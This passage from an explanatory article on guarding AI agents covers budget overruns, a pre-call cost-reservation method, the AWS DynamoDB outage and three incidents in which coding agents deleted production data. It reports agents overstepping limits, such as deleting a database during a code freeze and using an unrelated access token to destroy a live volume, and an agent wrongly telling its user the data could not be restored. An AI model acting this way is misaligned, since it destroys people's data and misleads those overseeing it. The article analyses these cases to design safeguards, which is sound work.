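| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Requests that carried more and more text | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No working budget control | 12 |
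| Several agents spending at once | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The largest loss, about €2,000 for one user, makes up most of the catalogue's total. Another user spent $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck in a loop while compressing its conversation history. Maintainers fixed several of the bugs within two days, but by then each had cost at least one user money.

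### Why a step limit can fail

Many agent programs limit how many steps an agent may take, and some operators rely on this limit to control spending. Khan tested the limit in CrewAI, a framework for building agents, using Llama 3.3 70B. The model sometimes wrote tool calls with mismatched brackets, which its provider rejected. CrewAI then retried internally, and those retries didn't count as steps. In all ten runs, the retries ran out and the program stopped with an error before reaching the step limit.

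The runs ended only because the internal retries had their own limit. If that limit had been higher, the agent could have kept spending without the step counter increasing.

Steps also vary in price. With Claude Haiku 4.5, runs under CrewAI's five-step limit cost 7.5 cents on average, about 14 times the test's half-cent budget.

### Reserving the money before each call

Khan's alternative is to reserve money before each model call. The software estimates the call's maximum cost from the length of the request and the maximum length of the reply. If that amount exceeds the remaining budget, the call doesn't run. Otherwise, the software sets the money aside and returns the unused part afterwards.

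Khan compared the reservation method with five existing controls on an agent caught in a retry loop, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a budget of 2 cents. Three of the controls limited steps or turns. The other two tracked spending but checked it only after each call, so they let through the call that exceeded the budget. The agent overspent in all 30 runs with all five controls, but never with the reservation method.

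Those 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness. Another 160 runs with varied randomness are better evidence, and the reservation method never overspent or refused a call it should have allowed in any of them. A four-line counter using the same estimate worked equally well for a single agent, so the benefit came from checking before the call rather than from Khan's software.

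Three agents sharing one budget overspent in all 30 trials when a simple counter tracked the balance, because each agent checked the balance before any of them had recorded its spending. Locking the balance while an agent checked it and reserved funds prevented this. The same lock keeps two refunds from together exceeding a daily cap.

However, the estimates are high. Khan's default method reserved on average six times what a call cost. In a trial with a 5-cent budget, it completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 with about a cent unspent. With a half-cent budget, it refused every call to Claude Haiku 4.5, so the agent did no work.

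The estimate can also be too low for models that reason before they answer, because providers may charge for hidden reasoning that the reply limit doesn't cover. The method relies on the provider to report costs correctly. In a simulation where the provider reported half the true cost, two-thirds of sessions went over budget.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

This outage involved ordinary automation, not an AI agent. It is useful here because the automation failed in the way a freshness gate is meant to prevent, and the company published a detailed account.

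DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to list. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently. Late on 19 October, two Enactors interfered with each other:

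1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It was, so the Enactor began updating the directory entries one by one.
2. Other updates blocked it on several entries. It kept retrying, but it never repeated the check.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied one of them to every entry.
4. The first Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
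5. The second Enactor ran a clean-up that deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied. This deleted the old plan that was now in use, and every address for the region's main entry disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in a state the Enactors couldn't repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. DynamoDB was unreachable through that entry for nearly three hours, and problems in other services lasted until the next afternoon.

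Each directory update was already a transaction, so an entry always received one complete plan, but the transaction didn't compare the plans' ages. A version guard in the same transaction could have rejected the old plan, however long the Enactor had been delayed. The clean-up needed a different check to confirm that the plan it was about to delete was not in use.

The outage also involved retries and health checks. When DynamoDB came back, the system that manages Amazon's servers tried to reconnect to so many of them that its attempts timed out. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, and the system made no progress until engineers limited new work and restarted machines.

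Later, health checks failed on some working machines because their network settings hadn't arrived yet. Software automatically took capacity out of service, which caused more connection errors, and engineers had to turn that software off. AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer (a system that spreads traffic across machines) can remove when health checks fail. A circuit breaker for refunds could also do more damage than the fault it is meant to contain if its health signal is wrong.

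Amazon's support site was designed to fail open, bypassing its account-checking system if that system didn't respond successfully. During the outage, the system returned invalid answers, so the bypass didn't trigger and the site locked out legitimate customers. Engineers deciding what happens when a gate fails should therefore plan for wrong answers as well as missing ones.

### Three agents that deleted live data

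In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day he found the agent had deleted a live company database during what he called a "code and action freeze". The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered it himself.

In a post that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He wrote that Replit had begun automatically separating development and production databases.

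The second case is from *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post by the engineer Alexey Grigorev in his newsletter, alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create duplicates.

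Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied the old state file across. He didn't notice that the agent then replaced the current file with the old one, which listed a live platform for online courses. The agent proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to finish, and Grigorev let it run. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, and the automatic backups he could see. Amazon found another copy and restored it 24 hours later.

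Grigorev was supervising the call, and the proposal seemed logical to him because he believed it covered only the duplicates. The command didn't show him what it would delete. An approval request that named the course database would have given him a much better chance of stopping the deletion.

The third case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the deletion request directly to Railway, the hosting company. The volume held the production database, and some rental companies were left without booking records for customers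 arriving the next morning.

Railway confirmed the deletion request (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Deletions made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

### What a gate would have needed

The gates in this table are hypothetical and untested. The right condition is easier to identify after an accident than before it.

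| Case | Condition to check before the action | Data needed | Did the data exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | The plan is still newer than the one in use | The age of both plans | Yes. The Enactor had compared them earlier |
| Replit | No freeze is in force | A freeze setting that code can read | Apparently only as an instruction to the agent |
| Course platform | Everything to be deleted is a duplicate made that evening | Terraform's deletion list and a list of the duplicates | Yes. Terraform can produce the first, and the agent reported that it had identified the duplicates |
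| PocketOS | The user asked for the deletion, and the volume holds no production data | The user's request and the volume's role | The request was in the conversation. Railway probably knew the volume's role, but the command contained only an ID |

Only the DynamoDB engineers had written the right condition in advance, and their software checked it too early.

Neither a circuit breaker nor a retry limit would have stopped the three deletions, because the services were working and carried out the requests. A confidence threshold might have helped, but none of the accounts includes a confidence score from before the deletion. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the request would affect only the test environment. This explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible one whether or not it is true.

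At PocketOS, where the check ran mattered as much as what it tested. Railway offers agents a set of approved tools through MCP, but this agent used a general command and a stored token, so a check on the approved tools would never have received the call. The check had to be in Cursor, where it could inspect every command, or at Railway, which could look up the volume.

Most of the companies' own fixes didn't depend on judging each call correctly. Railway made deletions reversible for two days, and Replit separated development data from live data. Grigorev turned on deletion protection, kept backups outside Terraform's control and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Reversible deletions and separate development data also allow a lower confidence threshold, because they reduce the damage from a wrong call.

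### What incident reports leave out

Even basic facts in incident reports can be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, refers to permanent data loss, but Lemkin had posted that the rollback worked, according to LatestLY. OECD's PocketOS entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records significant data loss, but Crane and Railway both later said the data had been restored, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

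First-hand accounts can conflict too. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access, while Abdelwahab wrote that tokens with narrower access existed but Railway's design didn't make the choice obvious. Each had a reason to emphasise the other side's mistakes.

Short summaries can also lead engineers to the wrong fix. Fortune (2026) traced Grigorev's loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but the live platform disappeared only after the agent swapped the state files. An engineer who relied on the summary might check for a missing state file and still allow the command that destroyed the platform.

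Reports of harm also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they don't include the total number of tasks agents ran. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases of damage without an attacker. That number would be alarming for 10,000 tasks but very small for a billion. Khan likewise makes no claim about how common overruns are. The catalogue has 18 entries from 2023 and 52 from 2025, but agent projects grew so much in between that the rate could have fallen.

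The way Khan found the cases affects what they can show, as with the mined reports of MCP faults. To reduce this problem, Khan looked at 20 other projects chosen by popularity instead of by budget complaints, and found similar reports in 12 of them. This makes it unlikely that overruns are confined to a few badly built programs, but it doesn't show how often a run goes over budget.

Finding a cause requires comparison cases. All three agents that deleted data could reach a live system, but that wouldn't be evidence that such access raises the risk if agents that never deleted anything had it just as often. We also can't tell from the reports how often a person in the same position would have made the same mistake, and Grigorev himself thought the destroy command made sense.

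Incident reports also leave out the cases where gates worked. If a gate had blocked the PocketOS deletion, Crane would have had no outage to write about. Khan found no overrun that was prevented before a user paid, but a search for complaints about overspending would rarely find one. New incidents keep appearing, such as an agent's reported deletion of the final cut of a Swedish television season (Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Without a count of the deletions that gates stopped, we can't tell from a growing list of incidents whether gates are getting better or worse.

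The same gap hides false blocks. A rule against all deletions by agents would have prevented all three losses of live data, so it looks perfect when judged by these cases alone. But it would also have stopped Grigorev's agent from removing the duplicates, which he had asked it to do.
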